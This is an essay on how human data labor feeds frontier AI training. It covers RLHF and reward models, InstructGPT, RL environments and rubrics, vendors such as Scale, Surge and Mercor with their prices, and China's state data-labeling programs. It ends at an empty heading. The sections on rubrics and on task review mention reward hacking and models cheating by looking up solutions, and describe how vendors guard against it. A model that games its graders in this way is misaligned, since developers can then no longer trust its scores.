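# State-Organized Human Data Labor as a Strategic Input to Frontier AI

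## How human work enters the training of AI models

Companies that build AI models pay people to make training and test material. These people write example answers, compare a model's answers, grade work against written rules and build tasks for models to practice on. This material is usually called human data. Much of the work is data labeling, or annotation, which means attaching a judgment or description to a piece of data, for example by scoring an answer or outlining a car in a photograph.

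Some governments now treat human data labor as something to organize. China has the largest known program, under its National Data Administration, created in 2023. Whether a large educated population could give a country an advantage in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, depends a good deal on what the labor does in training and at which stage. Some tasks take a literate adult a few minutes, while others take a team of bankers or lawyers a week or two.

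### Training on text

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. People wrote the text mostly for other purposes, and paid data workers contribute little at this stage.

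A pretrained model can continue almost any text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give some comic examples from GPT-3, which OpenAI had pretrained two years before. Faced with a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. Given a few lines of code and a question about the purpose of one list in them, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. Both outputs would look natural on a web page. (The team picked the prompts to make a point, though not the outputs.)

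Post-training, which follows pretraining, addresses this problem and uses most of the human data. The order has not changed since. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the testing report released with the models in September 2026, Anthropic describes pretraining the model and then post-training it to be an assistant that behaves as the company wants.

### Written demonstrations

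Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to show a model what to do. A worker gets a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and writes the answer the model should give. Developers then train the model to predict these answers token by token, as in pretraining, but on a far smaller and more carefully prepared set of texts.

The time needed to write a demonstration varies with the task. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) put the time at 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 4 minutes to write the summary. In *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, a demonstration took about 15 minutes, and the contractors usually had an undergraduate degree or more. The worker has to write clearly, follow a detailed instruction document and know the subject well enough to get the answer right. Subject knowledge is the difficult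 requirement, because fine-tuning a model on mediocre answers makes it more likely to produce them.

### Comparisons and the reward model

The next kind of human data is preference data. To produce it, a worker reads a prompt and two or more answers from the model, and records which answer is better. According to Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the main reasons preference data works so well is that judging answers is easier than writing them. Workers often use a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers generally reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. The winning answer may still be incorrect, because the worker only compares it with the other answers shown.

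For the book summaries, a comparison took about 1.5 minutes on top of the reading. When workers compared three summaries of the same passage in one sitting, the average time per comparison fell to 1.8 minutes including reading, versus 6.5 minutes for a demonstration. *WebGPT* reports a smaller saving, with 10 minutes for a comparison and 15 for a demonstration, presumably because comparing two researched answers requires checking both. But *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* notes that a comparison carries less than one bit of information, while a written demonstration may carry thousands.

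The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It needs a score for every attempt, far more scores than any team of workers could give in time. So developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The difficulty is that workers have supplied wins and losses, and training needs a number for each answer. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

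P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores that the reward model gives to answers A and B. If they are 2 and 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so the reward model in effect predicts a 73% probability that a person will prefer A. If the worker chose A, the training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) is the negative natural logarithm of 0.73, or 0.31. If the worker chose B, which had a predicted probability of 27%, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the gap between the scores in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the worker's choice, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, so a less expected choice produces a larger correction. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best fit the workers' choices.

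The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. It also assumes that a single number can stand for everything people like about an answer, but no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. *Lecture 8*, from a lecture series on the website of Lambert's book, notes that preferences can form such circles and that they also shift with framing and over time.

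Once the reward model is trained, it scores answers in place of people. The main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised fine-tuned model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

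### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, was the project that showed how much this procedure could do for a general language model. The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits people and sells the human data they make). A screening test checked whether candidates agreed with the researchers on sensitive content and on rankings. The training had three steps, each with its own set of prompts, and the contractors' work went into the first two:

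| Step | Prompts | What the contractors did |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | wrote an example answer to each |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | ranked 4 to 9 answers to each |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing; the reward model gave the scores |

Ranking several answers at once produces more comparisons from one reading of the prompt. Four answers yield 6 pairs for the Bradley-Terry formula, and nine yield 36.

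Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The final training run of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3 (60 units compared with 3,640).

The result shows that the small model had become much better at following instructions, as judged by contractors on prompts from OpenAI's own customers. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether it had merely learned the tastes of the 40 people who made its training data, and found that contractors who had made none of the data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The small model was not better than GPT-3 in every respect, however. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public tests, such as reading comprehension and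 translation from French, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back in.

The two datasets took too little labor to require a national program. The paper gives no total, but assuming 15 minutes for each demonstration and a generous half hour for each ranking, the work took about 20,000 hours, or ten people working full time for a year. It didn't require rare skills either, though about nine in ten of the 19 contractors who answered a survey had a university degree. More of the respondents were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American.

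### From rating answers to building tasks

Practice has changed a lot since 2022. For mathematics and code, developers can often do without human ratings. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs tests on the code, and the result is the score, called a verifiable reward. People still have to write the problems and the checks, and much of the human work has shifted to these tasks. Lambert writes that human-written answers drove early post-training, but that, apart from preference data, buyers of human data now mostly want prompts and tasks hard enough to test the best models.

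Many of these tasks come inside a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated setting with tools, in which a model can act and a grader scores the outcome. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people from AI developers and environment companies for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel. The task might be to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Building the copy is mostly ordinary engineering, and one copy can support hundreds of tasks. To write good tasks, the interviewees wanted people with knowledge of the field and long experience of using AI models, and put less weight on training in machine learning. By early 2026, office work of this sort was the area of growth.

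Much professional work, such as writing a legal memo, has no single right answer to check against. For this work, developers use a rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge (normally another language model) marks as met or not met. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues base the reward mainly on the share of required criteria that an answer meets, with extra terms for bonuses and penalties. An answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria then gets about 0.93, and one that meets 15 gets 0.5. An all-or-nothing check would give both zero, so training could not tell them apart. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites work in which combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

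Writing a rubric for training is slow because reinforcement learning tends to find and exploit any flaw in the grading, a problem known as reward hacking. At Surge AI, the data vendor where Mehta and colleagues work, an expert writes a prompt and a reference answer. The rubric writer reads several model answers, restates in plain words what the user wants and why, and then writes 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt. To test the judge that applies the rubric, the writer grades an answer by hand and checks whether the judge's verdict matches. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked the words "his heart" as a violation, so the writer had to spell out what alliteration means in poetry. A second expert reviews the result, and a senior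 reviewer settles disputes.

Simulating whole workplaces takes even more effort. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data vendor Mercor built 33 simulated workplaces with 256 professionals from banking, consulting and law, who averaged 12.9 years of experience. For each workplace, a team took roles such as partner and analyst and spent 5 to 10 days on an invented client project, producing an average of 166 files, including emails, spreadsheets and slides. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that a model could only do with those files, along with rubrics and reference answers. Colleagues who had not seen the tasks did 96 of them from scratch and found minor faults in one in ten. APEX-Agents is a benchmark for testing models, but a training set of this kind would need the same work. Four finance experts and competitors put about 2,095 hours into another benchmark,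 *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests models on financial spreadsheets. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) reports that the hundreds of tasks in Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, took thousands of hours.

Models already do some of this work. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of PowerPoint tasks, language models drafted the rubrics and six experts revised them in about 150 hours. The drafts saved a lot of time, though the experts still had to fix most of them.

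Anthropic still hires workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. The amount of each kind of human data that goes into a leading model is not public. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reports that the disclosures OpenAI and Anthropic filed under a California law list human-generated training data as a category but name no datasets. Lambert says the balance between human preferences and preferences from AI models is also unknown.

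### Human data goes stale

In post-training, preference data works best when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a close relative, because each family of models tends to answer in its own way. Lambert concedes that the evidence for this is patchy, but developers act on it. Under a typical contract, comparisons arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer adjusts the instructions as the model changes. A government therefore could not produce such data years ahead and store it.

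If a model fails every attempt at a task, or passes every one, the attempts all get the same score and training on them doesn't improve the model. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. As models improve, tasks that were once hard become too easy to be useful for training. A state would therefore need a steady supply of new tasks from people in close contact with whoever trains the models.

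### The argument for a state advantage

Despite this, some people in the industry think a state can win on data. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, his testimony to a US House committee, Wang (2025) put China ahead on data, the United States ahead on computing power and the two level on algorithms. He said the country that wins on data "will almost certainly win the AI race". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sells data, and he was asking Congress to invest in data. He also used the term "data" broadly, and much of his proposal concerned opening government records to AI systems, which has little to do with paying people to write and judge.

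Applied to human data alone, the argument needs four premises:

1. Human data is scarce: developers want more good material than they can get.
2. It improves models, including the most capable ones.
3. A state can mobilize the people who make it.
4. Rivals cannot easily get the same thing another way.

Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck, but one founder told them that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work. If that is right, a government that supplies more people would not relieve the main shortage. InstructGPT is good evidence that human data improves a model that has had none, but the case for state-organized data labor in 2026 requires a stronger claim. Rivals could have models write and grade the material, train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), or hire abroad, as OpenAI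 did for InstructGPT.

A government's ability to mobilize workers is harder to judge because it may depend on the kind of work. A government can probably find thousands of graduates to compare chatbot answers. It is much less clear that it can find bankers and lawyers with a decade of practice and get them to write tasks that a leading model fails because the tasks are hard rather than flawed.

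## The companies that sell human data and what buyers pay

AI developers hire some of these people themselves but get most human data from outside companies. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a market estimate that outside suppliers do 69% of all data labeling. The largest vendors are American, and the work they sell has changed a lot since OpenAI recruited its 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

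### From image tagging to professional work

Scale AI, founded in 2016, grew by labeling images for companies developing self-driving cars. Workers drew boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, a job that was quick to learn and usually paid little. Chatbots then created a market for people who could write well and compare answers, and as the models improved, demand moved to people who know a profession. *From Annotation To Expert Infrastructure*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, concludes that professional judgment in the form of realistic work has replaced cheap labor as the scarce input. Scale reports that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve RL environments.

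Several of the newer vendors started in recruitment. Mercor, founded in 2023, first made an AI tool for hiring, and Handshake ran a job network for university students. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) states that most of these firms eventually found more value in connecting experts with AI developers.

The workforce is still largely freelance. According to Sacra, Surge AI has about 50,000 contractors and 130 full-time employees. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* predicts a move to full-time specialists who work on the same tasks for months. Mechanize has an interest in this prediction because it sells RL environments, but Handshake is also moving that way. It employs about 800 experts full time, according to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

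### Meta's investment in Scale

In June 2025 Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale at a valuation of more than $29 billion, and Wang moved to Meta with some of his staff. Scale had sold to all the leading developers until then, but several of them mostly stopped buying after the deal. AllMind AI's *Exclusive-Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, a summary of a Reuters story, says OpenAI and Google were among those that left, for fear of exposing their data. Meta was a competitor, and a developer's orders show which skills it is trying to add and therefore what its models still do badly. Kourabi and Patel write that Scale still makes evaluations and holds some data contracts.

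A government program could face the same problem. If one state-backed vendor served several competing developers, it would have to convince each developer that the others could not see that developer's orders.

A security failure can also drive a customer away. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after attackers hit the company through its software supply chain in March 2026. The work had not resumed by late July, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of financial documents obtained by The Information.

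### The vendors in late 2026

Mercor has still grown quickly. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, and in June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. In July it bought Deeptune, a maker of RL environments, as Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that it raised $750 million in November and that its valuation had doubled in about a year.

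Surge grew without outside investors but sought some in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, reported a target valuation of $15 billion. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, reports that the highest valuation discussed in that year's talks was $30 billion.

| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion in 2024 (estimate) | over $29 billion, June 2025 | Sacra; 虎嗅网 |
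| Surge AI | $1.4 billion in 2025 | up to $30 billion, discussed in 2025 | Moreau |
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 | 茄子; Foody |
| Handshake | $1.1 billion a year, at the April 2026 rate (estimate) | – | Sacra |
| Turing | $300 million (estimate, no year given) | – | Sacra |
| AfterQuery | $100 million a year, at the April 2026 rate (estimate) | – | Sacra |

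These figures are rough, and sources disagree on which company was the largest in 2024. The Reuters story put Surge, at just over $1 billion, ahead of Scale, while Sacra, as well as Kourabi and Patel, credit Scale with $1.4 billion or more.

The market is concentrated by any of these numbers. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, cites an industry count that gives four American companies more than 75% of it, though the figure helps his argument for restricting their sales to China. Lu quotes an estimate of $3.77 billion for the whole market in 2024. If the definitions match, Scale and Surge alone would have had about two-thirds of that. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 smaller companies that sell RL environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers.

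There are also few large buyers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build general-purpose models. Anthropic is often the first customer of a new environment company, and Kourabi and Patel think it wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more, and is building its own human data team, which would save it the vendors' margins. Some developers also do the work in-house to keep their training priorities secret, according to Barber and Denain's interviews. Mercor wants a wider set of customers and expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company will open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese clients.

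### What the experts earn

*AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) quotes Mercor's rate guide, which lists expert pay at $75 to more than $200 an hour. Lu gives an industry-wide range from $15 for entry-level labeling to over $500 for some specialists. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million. If Mercor paid an average of $100 an hour, that bought 4.1 million hours in six months, roughly the work of 4,000 full-time people. At $50 an hour, it would be 8,000 people. Foody writes that more than five million experts in the company's network are "getting paid" to train models, but $410 million shared among five million people is about $80 each, so most of them must have done little or no work in that half-year. To match Mercor in hours, a country would need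 several thousand experts of the right kind, not millions, and a way of finding them.

### One task from order to delivery

Much of the money goes on work that has little to do with writing the task. Take an invented example, pieced together from what vendors and buyers describe. A developer tests its model and finds that it overlooks conflicts between the contracts in a company sale. It orders a few hundred tasks on this weakness from a vendor. The order states how hard the tasks should be, how the grading should work and what software setup they must run in. (Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic now prescribes the setup in most fields.)

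The vendor searches its network for lawyers who have handled the sale of a company, interviews them and offers them contracts, typically for at least three months. Meanwhile, its engineers build the environment. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody uses a legal example to explain the parts of an environment, which he calls worlds, apps and tasks. Here the world might be a law firm with one client's files, and the apps might be the firm's email and document store.

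A lawyer now plants a conflict in two of the contracts, writes the request a partner might send to a junior colleague, and adds the correct answer and a rubric. A second lawyer tries the task without seeing the answer. If the second lawyer fails, the task may be unclear or impossible. Then a model makes 64 or 128 attempts, and some buyers want to see at least one success. Reviewers read the high-scoring attempts for signs of cheating, such as looking up the solution. They also check whether the first lawyer wrote the task or had a chatbot do it. A task that fails any of these checks is repaired or thrown out. One founder told Barber and Denain that securing a task against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

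Vendors also pay to run AI models that do part of the checking. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on its employees' salaries, which don't include contractors' pay. That expense would be a burden for a state with many graduates but few AI chips.

After delivery, the developer checks whether the data helps. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese buyers run ablation experiments, which compare training with and without a vendor's data, and permanently drop suppliers whose data adds nothing. Bad data can also do damage. Auriel Wright, a former reinforcement learning researcher at Google whom Dagher quotes, said that broken environments "will make our models worse". If the data helps, the developer retests the model and orders more tasks on whatever it still gets wrong.

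### Prices and the quality problem

The best public information on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people, nine of them in writing. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, a figure Barber and Denain take from Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these, but 500 would cost only $10 million. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, can cost about $300,000.

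Most single tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and $20,000 is possible but rare. The sample of interviewees is small and some of them sell these products, but a researcher on the buying side confirmed the range a seller gave. If two-thirds of the price goes to experts, as at Mercor, a $2,000 task pays for about 13 hours of work at $100 an hour. A $200 task pays for 80 minutes, which has to cover both the writer and the reviewers.

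Two founders separately said that an exclusive sale costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Dagher takes this as a sign of how much developers gain from data their rivals lack. But the premium may reflect the vendor's lost sales more than the buyer's advantage. There are only a handful of large Western buyers, so four or five times the price would roughly make up for not selling to the others.

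Quality control at scale was the main bottleneck the interviewees described. One founder said that revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks that were good enough. A researcher complained that people who can oversee the work are hard to find, and that contractors need motivation beyond their pay. Another said that many environments are useless because their makers had AI write a buggy copy of a website and did no further work. Buyers also value staffing. A founder described the main value of the big vendors as "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a large project faster than a developer could by hiring. A government might well be good at staffing large projects quickly.

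### What cheap labor is worth

Suppose a government could get a developer its experts for much less. With a yearly data bill H and a compute bill C, the developer spends H + C. If the data bill falls by a share s, the developer saves sH, and its total cost falls by

sH / (H + C)

For example, a 70% saving on $1 billion of data, beside $20 billion of compute, is 0.7/21, or 3.3%.

The published figures are close to these. According to Lu, TIME reported in 2025 that each major developer spent roughly $1 billion a year on human data, and Anthropic had discussed spending more than that on RL environments alone. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2026 at about $19 billion, and The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives the same amount as the upper end for training. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing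 by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. That sum includes running the models for customers, so the saving looks smaller against it than it would against development spending alone.

The 70% figure is too high, however. Experts receive only two-thirds of what Mercor charges, so the data bill would fall by only two-thirds even if they worked for nothing. If a state program paid experts 70% less, say $30 an hour where Mercor pays $100, and all other costs stayed the same, the bill would fall by 47%.

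| Case | Data bill (H) | Compute bill (C) | Total saved if s = 70% | Total saved if s = 47% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | $1 billion | $20 billion | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| OpenAI, 2026 projection | $1 billion | $19 billion | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 as a yearly rate | $1 billion | $40 billion | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI, if its data bill has tripled | $3 billion | $19 billion | 9.5% | 6.4% |

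H is the least reliable number here because it dates from 2025 and vendors have grown a lot since, so the last row triples it. Anthropic's saving looks particularly small beside the growth in its spending. At fourfold annual growth, its compute bill rises by 1.1% in about three days.

Cheap labor is worth more to a developer that has less compute. If a developer spent $1 billion on data and $3 billion on compute, the 47% saving on data would cut its total spending by nearly 12%.

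The share is also larger for a single task, if one counts only the compute used to train on it. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that this compute costs about $2,400 per task. If the task itself costs $1,000, a 47% saving on it reduces the combined cost by 14%, from $3,400 to about $2,930. But compute spent on a useless task is wasted, so the saving disappears if one in seven of the cheap tasks is useless and none of the expensive ones are.

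### When a small cost holds up the rest

An input's share of total cost can understate its importance. A car maker spends very little on seat belts but can't sell a car without them. Kourabi and Patel make a similar point about reinforcement learning, which needs a steady supply of tasks that people mostly have to build from scratch. Barber and Denain warn that extra compute may be largely wasted without good tasks to train on.

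Suppose a developer has enough compute to train on 10,000 tasks in a quarter but can get only 8,000 good ones. If training on each task takes $2,400 of compute, the developer has no good use for $4.8 million of compute. The missing tasks would have cost $2 million at $1,000 each. A government that supplied them would be a real help, even if it charged the full price.

I think this reply is correct, but it changes what a state would have to offer. The developer in the example could pay double for the missing tasks and still gain more than it spent. So if good tasks remain scarce when buyers are this rich, it is probably because spending more doesn't produce them fast enough, and low wages would not change that.

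Sources disagree about what does slow them down. Mechanize says the experts' own knowledge is now the bottleneck, while the founder who told Barber and Denain that experts are easy to find blamed project management and quality checks. Mercor's huge and mostly idle network fits the founder's account better, although a large database doesn't guarantee that a senior lawyer, for example, will be free next month. If the founder is right, a state program would do the most good by training people to run these projects and catch bad tasks.

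## How the Chinese government organizes data labeling

China's labeling program grew out of a broader data policy. In April 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, named data a factor of production, alongside land, labor, capital and technology. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress and sees data as a contest between the two countries, describes the policy since then as a push to get companies and local governments to package, price and trade data (*The People's Republic of Data*, 2026). Labeling is one step in processing that data. A steelworks may have years of furnace readings, but a model developer can do little with them until someone has cleaned them and marked which batches were faulty.

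In 2020, China's human resources ministry added "AI trainer", which includes data labelers, to the official list of occupations. An official occupation can have skill standards and graded certificates, and the later policy on data labeling relies on both.

The Chinese government created the National Data Administration (NDA) in 2023 under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning ministry. Through its *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, which covers 2024 to 2026, the NDA sought to make data easier to get in fields such as manufacturing, farming, finance and healthcare, and to train large models for those fields. In May 2024, the NDA assigned seven cities, including Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha, to build national data labeling bases. Later documents call the seven "pilot cities".

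### The 2025 opinions

The main policy document on labeling, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025), came eight months later. "Opinions" are a common type of guidance to lower levels of government. The NDRC wrote these with the NDA and the ministries of finance and human resources, dated them December 26, 2024, and posted them on January 13, 2025.

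The four bodies want the labeling industry's compound annual growth rate to exceed 20% by 2027, but they give no starting year or amount in yuan. Counting from 2024, three years at 20% would make the industry 73% larger. *大模型加速落地背后，数据标注竞争正在升级* (Zheng Haiyun, 2026), an article in Zhejiang Daily, cites a forecast that the global market will grow 20.3% a year from 2025 to 2030. If the forecast is right, a Chinese industry that only just met the target would roughly keep its share of the world market.

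The opinions contain no budget either. Most of the measures steer money that other bodies spend:

| Instrument | Who pays or acts | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Government departments | Labeling companies |
| Demand from state-owned firms | The firms, under a campaign to make more use of their data | Labeling companies |
| Local bases | City governments, with space and subsidies | AI developers and labeling companies |
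| Tax breaks, research grants, investment funds | Tax offices, science programs, investors | Companies that do research or look likely to grow |
| Vouchers for data, algorithms and computing power | Local governments | Labeling companies |
| Training and certification | Colleges, employers, testing bodies | Workers and the companies that hire them |
| Technical standards | Government and industry committees | Buyers comparing one dataset with another |

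The first two instruments create customers for data labeling. A city that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions needs someone to sort and label old inquiries. The ministries want labeling to become a category of service that departments can buy, and they want a directory of public data that needs labeling. They similarly encourage state-owned firms, 14 of which will open more than 6 billion data records, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026). In an April draft, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), the National Data Administration asked government departments, state-owned firms and AI companies to set an example by paying for data, and wanted the purchases written into budgets.

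The state can probably create a lot of demand this way, since it has done so before. By the commission's account, government agencies and state-owned firms bought most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange, one of China's official data markets, as of 2023. But these customers buy what a ministry or a power company needs, so a labeling company that depends on their orders gets little practice finding tasks that the best models fail.

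The ministries hope for a few large labeling companies, formed partly through mergers, and a group of "unicorns" (valuable start-ups) and "gazelles" (fast-growing firms). The tax breaks are extra deductions for research spending and incentives for high-tech companies, so a firm that only hires people to draw boxes would get little from them. Vouchers for computing power may matter more for difficult labeling work, given how much Mercor spends on running AI models.

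Very little of this is compulsory. The ministries "encourage", "support" and "guide", and they tell local governments to help without specifying how much help to give. The opinions do not require AI developers to send work to a base. Separate 2023 rules on generative AI do require developers to write clear labeling instructions and train their labelers, and they also impose political requirements.

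### What a city puts in

*Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) gives the best account of the bargains between cities and companies. It draws on visits to 11 labeling sites in China between 2019 and January 2024 and on interviews with 192 people. A typical base had 50 to 100 workers and served one technology company. The city waived the rent for at least three years and covered the operating costs, then subsidized the rent for another five. In return, the company created local jobs. Larger sites worked for several companies at once. One in Chongqing had more than 500 workers and used four floors of a skyscraper free of charge. A manager thought it could easily grow to 1,000 workers.

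This kind of support suits work that needs office space for many people. It helps less with a project that needs a dozen tax lawyers for six weeks, because they already have offices and hiring them would cost much more than the rent.

Xinyu, a steel and lithium-battery city in Jiangxi province, already had a sizable data-labeling industry when the NDA selected it in August 2026. Baidu, the search and AI company, had opened a base there in June 2022. By the time of the selection, the city had more than 40 labeling and data companies with over 5,000 jobs, according to its own announcement, carried by 凤凰网 (2026) as *全省唯一！新余入选国家第二批数据标注先行先试城市*. If other cities are like Xinyu, a good part of the employment in official statistics would exist without the national program.

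### The June 2026 plan and its experts

The NDA issued the final version of its dataset plan on June 3, 2026, and the business outlet 第一财经 (2026) printed it in *国家数据局印发实施方案，推进行业高质量数据集建设行动*. The plan covers "high-quality industry datasets", where "industry" means almost any sector, including schools and hospitals. It aims to produce a set of datasets that have proved useful in practice by the end of 2028, but again doesn't specify how many.

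In the sentence of the plan most relevant to frontier AI, the NDA says it wants to set up a system for certifying industry experts and to involve them deeply in the specialist labeling needed for instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and answers) and reinforcement learning. These experts are supposed to produce datasets of professional knowledge and logical reasoning, which is close to what Mercor and Surge sell. The NDA also asks in the plan for data on planning complex tasks and on long chains of reasoning, for use in AI agents.

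The sentence on experts includes no number of experts, pay rate or buyer. A certificate could confirm that a person is a qualified tax lawyer, but not that the lawyer knows AI models well enough to write good tasks for them, which buyers also want to know.

The April draft had nearly the same sentence, so the NDA did not add expert work at the last minute or weaken it much. The only change is that the final plan drops registration and keeps certification. A register could have given companies a list of people to contact. The NDA may now want to help companies find experts another way. On October 27 it met officials from the pilot cities and their provinces and told them to build networks of labeling experts in each industry, as 钛媒体 (2026) reported in *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会*.

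Other changes from the draft went in both directions:

- On copyright, the draft proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use", which would have let developers train on more material without permission. The final plan speaks of "orderly" use of copyrighted works, with better rules for licensing and for sharing the income. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) took this area as a sign that the authorities were struggling with intellectual property.
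- On standards, the final plan is stronger. The NDA now wants government buyers to cite dataset standards in procurement and tenders, which would give sellers a commercial reason to follow them.
- On new labeling zones, the NDA removed a warning to local governments against rushing in and building copies of each other's projects.
- The list of priority sectors grew from 18 to 19 with the addition of social credit, the government's system for rating the trustworthiness of companies and people.

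The warning's disappearance is odd, because the problem remained. Hu Jianbo heads the National Data Development Research Institute, which runs the national dataset platform under the NDA's guidance. In *体系化推进行业高质量数据集建设行动* (2026), an article explaining the final plan, Hu still complains of low-grade duplication in dataset building. Hu also acknowledges, frankly for an official commentary, that much labeling is low-end work, the companies are small and scattered, workers lack a clear career path, and customers are reluctant to pay for data.

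Part of the plan for low-end labeling is to automate it. The NDA wants to promote three arrangements: a model labels and a person corrects it, a person labels and a model checks, or models do both. The third needs hardly any labelers. Yet the NDA also encourages university graduates to take up labeling, through flexible jobs and project work, to widen employment. These aims are compatible if the graduates move quickly into expert work, but the plan gives little detail on how a recent graduate becomes an expert.

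### Thirty-two more cities

At a trade fair in Guiyang in late August 2026, the NDA announced a second batch of 32 cities. *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作* (高, 2026) gives the new total as 39. The number of different cities seems to be at most 38, because the Hunan news site 红网 (2026) reports in *再获数据标注国家级试点，长沙工程机械产业智能化按下"加速键"* that Changsha is in both batches.

Changsha's selection in both batches makes sense because the first was for labeling in general, while the second gives each city a specialty. Changsha, a center of construction machinery, was assigned data on how cranes and diggers run, break down and get repaired. Xinyu has steel and battery materials. Fuzhou will concentrate on drone data, according to *福州入选国家第二批数据标注先行先试城市* (新华网, 2026).

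In October, ten cities in Jiangsu and Anhui provinces formed an alliance to build shared service platforms and recognize each other's data standards. *国家数据标注先行先试苏皖城市联盟成立* (每经网, 2026) reports that the alliance is meant to deal with scattered resources and conflicting standards.

### What the official counts measure

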